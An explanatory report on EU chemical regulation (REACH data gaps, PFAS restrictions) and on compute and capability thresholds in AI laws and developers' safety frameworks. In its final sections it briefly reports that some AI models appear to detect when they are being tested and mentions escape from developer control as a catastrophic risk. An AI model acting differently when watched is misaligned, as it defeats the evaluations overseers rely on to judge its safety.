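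Changes to the annexes could also reduce the data that companies have to supply. *Debunking CEFICs simplification agenda* (June 2026), by the EEB, a network of environmental campaign groups, describes a leaked set of proposals from Cefic, the European chemical industry association. It argues that many of the proposals would weaken the rules that generate hazard data, although Cefic presents them as technical improvements. In August the Commission's environment department highlighted research supporting a safety factor for mixtures. At the start of September, Lorusso reported that it was still unclear which annex changes the Commission would pursue.

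## What hazard classification misses

The paint company's additive carries no cancer warning. A painter reading the tin cannot tell whether scientists looked for tumours and found none or never looked, which REACH allows at 8 tonnes a year. The company has to tell ECHA if it lacked the data, but it doesn't have to tell the painter.

### Untested substances

The absence of a warning can be weak evidence that a substance is safe. Suppose, for illustration, that 50 out of 1,000 substances cause cancer, and companies have run reliable cancer studies on a random 100 of the 1,000. The studies would identify about 5 carcinogens, which would carry warnings. Of the 995 substances without a warning, about 45 would still cause cancer, which is 4.5%, compared with 5% before any testing. The 95 substances that passed the test do not cause cancer, but their labels look the same as those of the 900 untested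 ones.

Officials can do better than random testing if they start with suspicious substances, but they need some data to identify these, and for PFAS they often have very little. About 10,000 of these chemicals exist, and companies make and use more than 1,400 of them, according to the European Court of Auditors' *Der Ansatz der EU im Bereich PFAS ("Ewigkeitschemikalien")* (2026). The auditors found that EU law had not produced enough information to assess the hazards of most PFAS. They concluded that the principle REACH rests on, "no data, no market", had largely remained theory for this group.

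The rules can also put a careful company at a disadvantage. If it pays for an extra study and finds a hazard, it has to put a warning on its product, while a competitor selling a similar, untested substance does not. A company that suspects its substance is hazardous therefore has a commercial reason to do only the testing REACH requires.

### Data from the companies concerned

When data do exist, they usually come from the company that sells the substance. It commissions the studies, judges their quality and writes the summaries that ECHA receives. In the Stockholm University policy brief *European chemicals regulation needs greater transparency* (2019), Christina Rudén and Marlene Ågerstrand call this an inherent conflict of interest.

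Ellen Ingre-Khans examined 60 REACH dossiers for a doctoral thesis. Some gave comprehensive information on health and the environment, while others gave a few sentences of summary. Some omitted details of a study's design or reported the observed toxic effects incompletely. Outside scientists can seldom check a summary against the full study, because companies can keep the study confidential.

The German institute BfR and the European Commission have both evaluated REACH registrations and, according to the Stockholm University brief, found a remarkable lack of compliance and information that was often too poor for authorities to tell which substances needed action. In the Commission's evaluation, more than half of the checked dossiers broke the rules. A dossier can fail because the company gave a weak reason for skipping one test, so this figure doesn't show how many of the substances are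 dangerous.

ECHA has since checked many more dossiers, bringing the total to 16,100 by the end of 2025, or 23.5% of all dossiers, according to ChemRadar's *ECHA Releases 2025 Annual Statistics on Chemical Evaluations* (2026), a compliance consultancy's summary. These dossiers concerned only 2,380 substances, because widely sold substances have many registrants. That is about 19% of the roughly 12,500 substances implied by Botham and colleagues' figures, and less than 10% of the more than 25,000 for which ECHA holds registration data.

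In 2025 ECHA carried out 214 compliance checks on nearly 1,200 dossiers, covering 196 substances, and issued 208 decisions requesting more data. Product Safety Letter's *ECHA Faulted 208 for REACH Data in 2025* (2026) attributes all the requests to that year's checks, which would mean almost every check found something missing. Some of the decisions probably came from earlier checks, since companies and member states can comment on draft decisions before ECHA adopts them. ECHA also looks for substances of potential concern when choosing what to check, so the failure rate among all dossiers may be lower.

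ECHA's fourth report on REACH and CLP, published in June 2026, covers 2021 to 2025. ECHA evaluated more than 10,000 dossiers in those five years and issued 1,198 decisions, according to ChemRadar's *ECHA Releases Five-Year Operation Report on REACH and CLP Regulations* (2026). The decisions requested 6,693 pieces of information, an average of between five and six each. ECHA reports that dossiers have improved but that many substances are still waiting for a full evaluation (Transition Pathways Platform, *Five years on*, 2026).

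These checks have concentrated on substances above 100 tonnes a year. ECHA has screened all the dossiers in those bands and checked 34.5% of the substances for compliance. This focus makes sense if tonnage indicates exposure, and these dossiers also contain more studies to check. But a company in a low band already has to supply fewer studies, and ECHA has been less likely to check them.

Checking every low-volume dossier would not close the gap either, because a compliance check can only enforce the requirements for the company's tonnage band. Even if the paint company's dossier for 8 tonnes passed in full, ECHA wouldn't know whether the additive causes cancer.

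ECHA's requests produce useful data, though not always promptly. In 2025 it followed up 241 earlier requests. About 70% of companies had sent what it asked for, and it referred the remaining cases to national authorities for enforcement. In more than 15% of cases, ECHA recommended that authorities consider further controls. Member states also completed closer evaluations of 14 substances that year and recommended considering further controls for 12 of them. A high proportion was to be expected, because officials had chosen these substances when they were already worried about them.

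### One substance, two classifications

Suppose a rival also sells paint containing 0.5% of the additive, and both companies have the same animal study, which found tumours but had design flaws. The paint company considers the evidence good enough for category 1B and prints a cancer warning. The rival chooses category 2, so at this concentration its paint needs no cancer warning. Customers who compare the tins will probably think the rival's paint is safer.

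Some differences between companies' classifications are legitimate, because one company's product may contain a toxic impurity that the other's does not. Others result from judgement or self-interest, and an outsider who sees only the two labels cannot tell why they differ.

Joint registration reduces the problem because companies normally share one set of studies and one classification, but they can opt out and submit their own dossier. In 2025 ECHA checked 13 of these separate dossiers, covering 11 substances, and found almost all of them non-compliant. The sample is small, but it suggests that companies that opt out need closer checks.

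A harmonised classification is binding for the hazards it covers. The EU added or revised 202 of them between 2021 and 2025, including 63 for category 1A or 1B CMR substances. ECHA's classification inventory covers about 360,000 substances. Most will never need an official decision, but buyers and inspectors have only company judgements to rely on for the great majority.

### The wait for controls

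Controls can take years even after officials agree that a substance is hazardous. Nobody disputed the hazard of the plasticiser DEHP when it was added to the Candidate List, but the limit that also covered most imported consumer goods did not take effect until nearly twelve years later.

The European Court of Auditors found that the restriction procedure for PFAS takes five years on average. Assessing the hazards beforehand can take many more years and is sometimes inconclusive.

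Limited staff and expertise account for part of the delay. ChemRadar reports that ECHA's scientific committees have growing workloads and fewer members than before. Applications for authorisation can also cause a backlog. ECHA received about 230 between 2021 and 2025, and nearly 90% concerned chromium(VI), a group of carcinogenic compounds used in metal plating. Many came from individual users after a ruling by the EU's Court of Justice.

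Restrictions also depend on political choices. In 2022 the Commission published a list of planned restrictions, including rules for flame retardants, bisphenols and PFAS. A review by the EEB and the environmental law group ClientEarth found nearly two thirds of the 22 files effectively frozen. The Commission's count of 11 restrictions adopted since 2022 looks better, but it measures something different, because an adopted restriction may cover a narrow use while a broader file on the same list makes no progress.

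Some of this time improves the decision, because companies can correct mistakes and users can explain which products have no substitute. The harm from waiting depends on how quickly the substance breaks down. If a solvent breaks down within days, its concentration falls soon after companies stop using it. If companies release 100 tonnes a year of a substance that hardly breaks down, about 500 tonnes enter the environment during a five-year procedure, and a later ban doesn't remove them.

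### Replacing one PFAS with another

Companies often respond to a ban by switching to a similar substance, because it is likely to do the same job in existing equipment. But it may also share the banned substance's hazard. In PFAS, for example, the strong bonds between carbon and fluorine that make the chemicals resist heat, water and grease also stop them from breaking down in the environment.

PFOA is a PFAS that manufacturers used for decades to make fluoropolymers, including the non-stick coating on frying pans. ECHA added it to the Candidate List in 2013 because it is toxic to reproduction and meets the criteria for persistent, bioaccumulative and toxic (PBT) substances. A broad EU ban took effect in July 2020. By then, fluoropolymer makers had already replaced PFOA with HFPO-DA, often called by the trade name GenX. HFPO-DA is a smaller molecule with an extra oxygen atom, but it is also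 persistent, and ECHA had added it to the Candidate List a year before the PFOA ban took effect.

Officials had to build a new case against PFOA's replacement rather than apply PFOA's classification to it, because the law requires each substance to be classified on its own evidence. Read-across, which uses data from a similar chemical, can help, but the two molecules behave differently in the body, and companies can use those differences to dispute the comparison.

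Bisphenols followed a similar course. The EU banned bisphenol A, which is toxic to reproduction, from the thermal paper used for till receipts from January 2020. Many paper makers switched to bisphenol S. In January 2023 ECHA added bisphenol S to the Candidate List as toxic to reproduction and an endocrine disruptor.

The European Court of Auditors found that PFAS restrictions often lead to this kind of replacement. Both of REACH's triggers make it more likely. A new substitute starts with small sales, so the tonnage bands require few tests. Few tests lead to few hazard classifications, so the substitute looks safer than the well-studied substance it replaces.

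This also makes official statistics on hazardous chemicals hard to interpret. The European Commission's *Fitness Check of the most relevant chemicals legislation (excluding REACH)* (2019) reports that EU production of the chemicals most hazardous to the environment fell by 18% between 2004 and 2016. The Commission saw this as a possible sign that companies were moving to less hazardous substances. But the figures rely on classifications, so they would also fall if companies switched to untested substances that were just as hazardous.

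### The proposed restriction on all PFAS

Restricting PFAS one at a time would take far too long. ECHA received 14 restriction files for all kinds of chemicals between 2021 and 2025, or just under three a year. At that rate, if every future file covered one PFAS, restricting the 1,400 in use would take about 500 years. Files can cover several substances, so the actual time would be shorter, but still far too long.

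In 2023 Germany, the Netherlands, Denmark, Sweden and Norway therefore proposed restricting the whole group. Their structural definition covers, with a few exceptions, any substance with at least one carbon atom that carries two or three fluorine atoms and no hydrogen, chlorine, bromine or iodine. A company cannot escape the restriction by shortening the molecule or adding an oxygen atom if this fluorinated part remains. Officials also do not have to prove that each member is toxic, because the case for restriction rests mainly on persistence, which the members or their breakdown products share.

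The main objection to the group approach is that PFAS differ in other ways. Some dissolve in water and reach people through drinking water, whereas fluoropolymers are solid plastics, and their makers argue that they pose little risk during use. Supporters reply that making and disposing of these plastics still causes emissions. The proposal deals with some of these differences by exempting particular uses, many of them temporarily, instead of excluding whole families of PFAS.

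ECHA's two committees have given their opinions. The Committee for Risk Assessment completed its work on 2 March 2026 and supported restricting the whole PFAS group, according to Linklaters' *EU universal PFAS restriction process enters its decisive phase*. It confirmed the concerns about persistence, build-up in living things, mobility and some health effects, and considered the existing rules insufficient to control emissions (ECHA, 2026). If the EU grants exemptions, this committee wants extra conditions for users, such as labels and instructions for safe use and disposal.

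The Committee for Socio-economic Analysis, which weighs costs and alternatives, supported a broad restriction with targeted exemptions and adopted its final opinion on 19 November 2026. That was almost five and a half years after the five countries formally announced their plan in July 2021, according to Blue Frog Scientific's *Universal PFAS Restriction*, and they had started collecting evidence more than a year before the announcement.

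Even so, the evaluation is incomplete. Arnold & Porter's *ECHA Committees Advance Broad PFAS Restriction Under REACH* (2026) noted in March that the socio-economic committee did not have enough analysis to judge whether a restriction or an exemption was proportionate for some sectors. The Commission must now draft the restriction, member states will vote on it, and the European Parliament and the Council can then scrutinise it. Boursorama's *Polluants éternels* (2026) reports that the legislation is planned for early 2027. Transition periods would delay its effects further.

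The European Court of Auditors found that nobody has started another EU restriction procedure for PFAS since the five countries made their proposal. This side effect of the group approach avoids duplicate work, but narrower rules for the worst uses might have taken effect sooner. Some member states have adopted their own restrictions rather than wait. The auditors recommend that the Commission speed up the decision, with a target date of 2027, without prejudging the outcome.

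Delay could be expensive. A European Commission study puts the cost of PFAS pollution at about €440 billion by 2050 if contamination continues at current levels, according to The Brussels Times' *'Forever chemicals' pollution may cost EU €440b by 2050*. The figure covers clean-up and harm to health and the environment, but its health costs include only a few PFAS that the EU already regulates, out of thousands. However, the auditors did not examine the economic effects of restricting PFAS, which manufacturers of semiconductors and medical devices use.

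### Accidental mixtures

CLP has rules for deliberate mixtures such as paint, but a painter also takes in chemicals from food, water, furniture and other people's products. No company is responsible for that combination, and nobody classifies it.

The European Commission's *Researchers call for greater consideration of chemical mixtures* (2026) describes a policy paper in *Science* that illustrates the problem with a "risk cup", an idea from the US Environmental Protection Agency's work on pesticides. Each substance fills part of the cup:

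share of the cup = exposure ÷ safe dose

A painter who takes in three substances at 40%, 50% and 30% of their safe doses is within the limit for each, but the combined exposure is 120% of the safe level. Adding the percentages assumes that the substances act in similar ways, as the Seveso calculation does for toxic gases on an industrial site.

The paper supports a version of the proposed mixture factor, which would lower each substance's limit to allow for exposure to others. With a factor of 5, five substances at their new limits would together reach exactly the total acceptable risk. The drawback is that a single factor would also apply to a substance that people encounter almost alone.

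### The dispute over hazard-based controls

These gaps mostly leave dangerous substances uncontrolled. Industry, by contrast, complains that hazard-based rules also ban safe uses. The industry association Cefic wants the EU to base regulation on assessed risk and not only hazard, according to *REACH revision abandoned* (2026), a notice from the flame-retardant trade group pinfa.

Ball and colleagues explain that generic rules based on hazard categories rarely take into account whether people's exposure exceeds the safe dose, and are typically based on the assumption that no exposure can be shown to be safe. Suppose a household product exposes people to a thousandth of the safe dose of a reproductive toxicant. A regulator relying on a risk assessment would probably allow the product, but if the substance is in category 1B, the Commission could still propose a ban under Article 68(2).

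Bans based on hazard alone can cover uses where the hazard does not arise. The clearest example is the ban on skin creams containing substances that cause cancer only when inhaled. But these bans mainly concern consumer products, and several have exceptions. Factories can still use the solvent NMP if they control workers' exposure, and intermediates do not need authorisation.

Production figures also suggest that a hazard classification rarely ends a substance's use. In 2016, chemicals classified as hazardous to health made up about 62% of EU chemical production by weight, down from about 66% in 2004, according to the European Commission. CMR substances alone amounted to about 33 million tonnes. These totals include fuels and industrial chemicals that consumers may never touch, so they don't measure how many harmless uses the EU has banned. Counting those would require exposure data for each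 banned use.

Defenders of hazard-based controls say that exposure data are usually missing, and the evidence largely supports them. Arnot and colleagues' model allowed for a 500-fold error in estimated releases of a typical chemical, and ECHA's 2026 report again lists gaps in exposure data as a problem for the agency's committees. If the estimate for the household product were 500 times too low, its users would take in 0.1 milligrams per kilogram a day. That is still below the safe dose, but by a factor of 2 instead of 1,000.

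Companies also find new uses for substances. Ball and colleagues, who favour starting from exposure, acknowledge that their approach can then leave gaps in the hazard data. A solvent that workers handle for a few minutes a week may not need a long-term study, but if another company puts it in a cleaning spray, someone has to notice the change and reassess the solvent.

Regulators can still control exposure when they know its main sources and can measure the results. Consumers' exposure to lead fell by an estimated 89% in the EU between 1990 and 2011, after measures on petrol, paint, toys and drinking water. The European Commission attributes this at least partly to EU law. Doctors could follow the decline in blood samples, but few other chemicals have been measured this way for as long. Even so, the Commission cites an estimate that continuing exposure to lead causes 45,000 premature deaths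 a year.

Defenders also argue that waiting for a full risk assessment takes years. The five-year average for PFAS restrictions supports this, but hazard-based controls can be slow too. In October 2015, the Commission consulted the public on its limits for CMR substances in clothing, which took effect five years later. Even with the shortcut in Article 68(2), officials had to settle the limits, win a vote and give manufacturers time to adapt. Most of the substances also needed an official classification first, which itself takes years.

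The case for acting on hazard is strongest when a mistake would be hard to reverse. A company may show that its use of a very persistent substance causes hardly any exposure today, but after thirty years of similar releases, people could face close to thirty times the concentration that the first year produced. The case for a ban based on hazard alone is much weaker for a substance that breaks down quickly and stays inside a closed process.

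Ball and colleagues suggest a compromise in which regulators sort exposure into categories, as they already do with hazard. A grid combining the two would allow the most hazardous substances only where exposure is low, and would limit high-exposure uses to low-hazard substances. This would be quicker than a full risk assessment and would account for exposure as well as hazard. But someone would have to put every use in the right exposure category, and the companies that know most about a use often want to continue it.

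As part of the shelved REACH revision, the Commission had planned to extend hazard-based bans on consumer uses from CMR substances to others, including endocrine disruptors.

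## Compute thresholds and capability tests in current AI rules

Lawmakers who wrote the first rules for advanced AI models mostly chose training compute as the trigger for legal duties. In their own safety policies, developers mostly use dangerous-capability tests to decide how closely to guard a model. A developer that crosses a legal compute threshold usually has to assess what its model could do, but none of the laws described here sets a test result at which the developer must add safeguards.

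### The two thresholds in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, covers general-purpose AI models, which can do many tasks and which other companies build into their products. The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes two levels of duty. Every developer must have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the model's training data. Most must also keep technical documentation and inform the companies that build on the model, although openly licensed models can be exempt. If a model presents "systemic risk", its developer must also, even if the model is openly licensed, evaluate it, try to provoke harmful behaviour, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

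The Act gives no number for the first level, so the European Commission set one in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). A model normally counts as general-purpose if training it took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. Training a model with a billion parameters takes roughly that much compute. The draft had suggested 10²², according to the law firm Orrick's comparison of the two versions, *EU Commission* (2025). The Commission raised the figure because the examples below 10²³ were research models from universities and non-profit groups, which it did not think the Act should cover.

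The 10²³ FLOP figure is only indicative. A model that just transcribes speech is not general-purpose even at 10²⁴ FLOP, while a model below the figure is general-purpose if its abilities are unusually broad. In July 2025, The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* reported that the research group Epoch AI had found at least 201 models above the figure and another 126 that might exceed it.

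The threshold for systemic risk is a hundred times higher. The Act applies the stricter duties to models with "high-impact capabilities", which match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It presumes that any general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has these capabilities. The European Commission's *Article 51*, an online copy of the law as amended to 27 July 2026, still has this figure. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act that month, postponed other parts of it, including the rules for high-risk AI systems.

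The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models itself, restrict their access to the market and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

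### Contesting the presumption

A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching 10²⁵ FLOP or of learning that it will. Developers reserve computing capacity well in advance, so under the guidelines they should estimate total training compute before the main training run begins. The notification may therefore arrive before the model exists.

The developer can argue in the notification that its model does not present systemic risk, but it must supply the evidence. Suppose it uses 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train an inefficient design and expects benchmark scores well below those of the leading models. It could submit those forecasts, along with details of the model's design and training data. Arguing that the model matches the leaders but refuses dangerous requests would fail, because the Commission does not accept safeguards as a reason for exemption. The stricter duties continue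 to apply while the Commission considers the case.

"High-impact" is a relative standard that the Commission expects to rise as the most advanced models improve, so abilities that qualify one year may not qualify a few years later. This keeps the strictest duties on the leading developers, but a model that can help someone build a weapon is no less dangerous after a better model appears.

The Commission can also designate a model that falls below the threshold, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientific experts. Annex XIII to the Act, reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, lists what it must consider:

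- the number of parameters
- the quality or size of the training data
- training compute, or related figures such as cost, time and energy use
- the types of input and output, including special inputs such as biological sequences
- benchmark results and evaluations, including the model's autonomy and the tools it can use
- its reach in the EU market, which the Act presumes to be high once at least 10,000 registered businesses have access
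- the number of registered end-users

The last two criteria concern how widely people use a model, which training compute does not measure. The European Commission has said that autonomy or tool use can be decisive for the models behind AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. According to the European Commission's *Article 52*, a developer with new reasons can ask for a reassessment six months after a designation. The same article requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date.

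Officials can designate a model only if they know about it. Developers do not have to notify them of models trained with less than 10²⁵ FLOP, so officials have to rely on published results, the expert panel or reports from users.

### Estimating training compute

The rule of thumb of 6 × parameters × training tokens comes from counting operations. For each token, a standard language model performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction (one multiplication and one addition) and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. The Commission's guidelines apply the formula to an unnamed model with 1.7 billion parameters and 36 trillion training tokens:

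6 × (1.7 × 10⁹) × (36 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.7 × 10²³ FLOP

This model is above the 10²³ guideline but would need 27 times as much compute to reach 10²⁵. Some large models use only part of their network for each token, and for those the calculation should include only the parameters in use.

Developers can instead start from their hardware:

training compute = number of chips × seconds of use × peak operations per second × share of peak speed achieved

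Either method will do if the developer believes the estimate is accurate to within 30%. That margin matters near a threshold, because a developer that reports 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP may have used 1.04 × 10²⁵.

For the 10²⁵ threshold, developers must count the compute used for the main training run, later rounds of training, and generating private training data, including data they throw away. If a developer generates 100 answers and trains on the best ten, it must count the compute for all 100. Developers may leave out safety tests, failed experiments and the training of a "parent" model whose outputs they use to train a smaller one. This last exclusion lets a small model gain abilities that took far more compute to create.

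Companies that modify someone else's model normally take on a developer's duties only if they use more than a third of the compute used to train the original. This rule protects thousands of businesses that make small adjustments, but the amount of compute used for a modification does not show how much it changes what the model can do.

Officials largely have to take reported compute figures on trust. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, notes that neither the EU, the United States nor the United Kingdom has an independent technical way to confirm that a reported figure is accurate or that a company has disclosed every large training run. Cloud companies' records could help. Ansari cites classifiers that used signals such as power consumption and network traffic to distinguish AI training from other work with 95% accuracy, but nobody has systematically tested them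 against customers who try to disguise their activity. An external study for the Commission, in the *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, also discusses the difficulty of verifying declared and undeclared training runs.

### Compute thresholds in the United States

Executive Order 14110, which President Joe Biden signed in October 2023, set the first American compute threshold. It required developers to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to the federal government and to share the results of their safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10²³, a thousand times lower. The order was unusual in adjusting a compute threshold to the type of harm a model might cause. It also covered very large computing clusters. President Donald Trump rescinded the order in January 2025.

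California then passed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which has applied since January 2026. It defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including those used for later fine-tuning and other significant modifications. Anyone who has trained or started training such a model must publish a transparency report when releasing a new one and report critical safety incidents to the state.

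SB 53 adds a financial trigger by requiring developers whose group had revenue above $500 million in the previous year to also publish a safety framework. The framework must explain how they decide whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk and what they will do about it. The law counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage, for example if a model helps with a biological weapon or escapes its developer's control. Developers choose their own capability thresholds, but California can fine them up to $1 million per violation if they do not follow their published frameworks.

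New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, after agreeing amendments with the legislature that brought it much closer to SB 53. Like SB 53, it combines a threshold of 10²⁶ operations with revenue above $500 million. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, whereas California normally allows 15 days. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 was broader in that it explicitly covered models distilled from a frontier model if the new model's computing cost more than $5 million.

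| Rule | Compute threshold | Main consequence | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU guidelines | 10²³ FLOP, plus language, image or video output | Documentation, copyright policy, summary of training data | Applied since August 2025 |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | Evaluation, risk reduction, incident reports, security | Fines possible since August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations | Transparency and incident reports, plus a safety framework above $500 million in revenue | Applied since January 2026 |
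| New York RAISE Act | 10²⁶ operations and revenue above $500 million | Published safety framework and incident reports | Applies from January 2027 |
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for biological-sequence models | Reports to the federal government | Rescinded in January 2025 |

A model at 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP therefore faces the EU's strictest duties for general-purpose models but none under SB 53. The revenue test spares small companies the cost of writing a framework, but a start-up with little revenue can still build a dangerous model if investors pay for the computing.

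*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom had requested, called thresholds "often imperfect but necessary". It advised lawmakers to make it possible to change a threshold's metric as well as its number. SB 53 partly does this. From 2027, a state department must review the law's definitions every year and recommend changes, which would take effect only if the legislature adopted them.

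### Capability thresholds in developers' safety frameworks

A safety framework names the abilities that worry the developer, sets levels for each, and lists the safeguards that a model at each level needs. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks abilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has two levels, "High" and "Critical". In biology and chemistry, a model is High if it could give people with only basic technical training meaningfully more help than the tools available in 2021 in creating a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it releases a High model. A Critical model also needs them during development.

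No single test shows whether a model meets such a definition, so developers ask the model questions about laboratory problems, have experts examine its answers, and run trials in which people attempt part of a dangerous task with and without it. Google DeepMind sets alert levels below its formal thresholds so it has time to prepare safeguards.

Anthropic acted on an inconclusive test result when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Its policy at the time called for stronger safeguards, known as ASL-3, once a model could significantly help someone with a basic technical background make or obtain a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. In one trial, described in the model's system card (the safety report published with a model), participants had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25% on average, and those who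 could also use Claude Opus 4 scored 63%. The groups were small, and each average had a margin of error of about 13 percentage points.

Anthropic activated the ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution, without concluding that the model had crossed the threshold. It had ruled this out for every earlier model but could not do so for this one. The safeguards included classifiers that check conversations for weapons-related content and can block answers, and tighter security around the model's parameters. OpenAI used similar reasoning in February 2026, when it treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity although it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level.

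This approach avoids a long wait for proof while people are already using the model. A false alarm also does fairly little harm, because the developer can still sell the model, although the classifiers sometimes block legitimate biologists. If the safeguard were a ban on release, it would be much harder to accept a standard triggered by being unable to rule out danger.

Developers can also rewrite their frameworks. When Anthropic revised its policy in February 2026, it dropped a promise not to train models for which it lacked adequate safeguards. OpenAI's framework lets the company relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable protection, provided that OpenAI says so publicly and judges that the change does not meaningfully increase overall risk. California's law allows penalties against a company for ignoring its framework, but not for weakening it.

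The EU's voluntary Code of Practice asks developers of models with systemic risk to define risk tiers based on capabilities and to decide in advance which tiers are acceptable. It names four risks developers must examine: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of human control; and harmful manipulation. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, notes that the Commission had not yet requested formal technical standards for general-purpose models and was pointing developers to the code instead. Developers in Europe therefore also have considerable freedom in setting their thresholds.

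### What compute thresholds miss

Epoch AI calls training compute a useful proxy for general ability because models trained with more of it tend to score higher on benchmarks. But a fixed threshold does not adjust as this relationship changes over time.

Ansari cites an estimate that the compute used for the leading models doubles about every six months. At that rate, developers who were using 10²⁵ FLOP when negotiators agreed on that figure as the EU threshold in December 2023 would be using 64 times as much, or 6.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, three years later. The threshold therefore covers more and more models that use far less compute than the leading ones. Epoch AI has identified 33 publicly disclosed models that it estimates at or above 10²⁵ FLOP. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast between 103 and 306 by the end of 2028.

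Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the threshold but that the Commission had not committed to doing so. Article 51 requires it to amend the threshold when necessary but sets no date or formula. Ansari mentions a recommendation to raise the threshold to 10²⁶ and review it periodically. Raising it would ease the burden on developers of mid-range models, but it would also remove the automatic duty to evaluate models that may still be able to do serious harm.

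Efficiency gains have the opposite effect, because they let developers reach a given ability with less compute. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. If that continued for three years, abilities that took 10²⁵ FLOP in December 2023 would take about 4.4 × 10²³ FLOP in December 2026. Their range of 5 to 14 months gives between about 7 × 10²² and 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Gundlach and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, found that many of the gains appear mainly in large models, so developers of small ones may have benefited much less.

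In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which solved 79.8% of the problems on a demanding American mathematics competition, about the same as OpenAI's o1, then one of the best models available. DeepSeek built R1 on a model that uses 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the formula, that training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a third of the EU threshold. Further training added to the total but probably did not triple it. The Commission could have designated such a model, but the compute presumption would not have applied.

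#### Distillation

Distillation trains one model on the outputs of another, usually a larger one. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes fine-tuning an existing 32-billion-parameter model on about 800,000 examples, most of them written by R1. The resulting model solved 72.6% of the same competition problems. The existing model solved 47% when DeepSeek instead trained it by trial and error, without examples from R1.

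Even if the examples averaged 10,000 tokens and DeepSeek trained on them twice, the fine-tuning would have used about 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, less than 0.1% of the compute used to train the original 32-billion-parameter model. That is far below the one-third level at which the EU normally treats a modifier as a developer. Because parent models are excluded, R1's own training would not count.

The EU's exclusion is practical because a company that buys answers from another developer's model may not know how much compute went into it. New York's original bill avoided this problem by using two other criteria, whether the parent was a frontier model and how much the new model cost. But even its $5 million minimum would have missed a fine-tuning run as small as DeepSeek's.

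#### Specialised models

A model that works only with biological data can affect biological risk even if it cannot hold a conversation. Evo 2, which the Arc Institute and its partners released in February 2025, processes and generates DNA sequences. Its developers trained the 40-billion-parameter model on 9.3 trillion tokens of genetic data, using about 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That was 20 times the special threshold in the US order, which was no longer in force when Evo 2 was released.

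Evo 2 is below both the EU's 10²⁵ threshold and California's 10²⁶. Lowering the thresholds would not bring it under either law, because both cover only general-purpose models. Annex XIII mentions biological sequences, but the Commission can designate only general-purpose models. Evo 2's developers left viruses that infect animals and plants out of the training data to reduce the danger, though none of these laws required it.

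#### Computing at the time of use

A model can often solve harder problems if its user pays for more computing, which lets it write out longer reasoning or produce many answers and choose among them. DeepSeek tested this with R1-Zero, an experimental version of R1. The model solved 71% of a set of competition problems with one attempt per problem. When DeepSeek took the most common of 64 answers to each problem, the score rose to 86.7% with no extra training.

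*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) examines the EU Act, the rescinded US order and the UK's emerging rules, and finds that none imposes a duty based on the computing a model uses when it answers. Ansari suggests that an ability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP of training when the model answers in one pass might need only 10²⁴ FLOP of training if users let it reason for longer or sample many answers. These figures are illustrative. Extra computing at the time of use helps most with problems whose answers are easy to check or where most attempts agree, and does little for a model that lacks the necessary knowledge.

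A model's capabilities also depend on the software around it. If a company connects an ordinary model to a web browser, a memory and programming tools, the model may be able to complete tasks that its developer never saw it complete. Ansari still considers training compute useful for initial screening, but does not think it should be the only basis for regulation.

### What capability tests miss

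A test can show that a model is able to do something, but a model may fail only because the testers used weak methods. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain et al., 2023) reviewed techniques such as better prompts, access to tools and light fine-tuning. Most improved benchmark results more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and they typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. A developer that tests a model for three weeks with simple prompts may therefore underestimate what users will be able to do with it over the following two years.

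Safety training makes the problem worse, because when a model refuses a dangerous question, testers cannot tell whether it knows the answer. Developers often test a version without such training. OpenAI went further before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025. It fine-tuned the model to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, as a malicious user might, and the model still did not reach OpenAI's High capability level. This result is much stronger evidence of limited capability than an ordinary failed test, but the fine-tuning takes time, skill and computing that smaller developers may not have.

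Some models also show signs of detecting when they are being tested, so their behaviour in a test may not reliably predict their behaviour in use.

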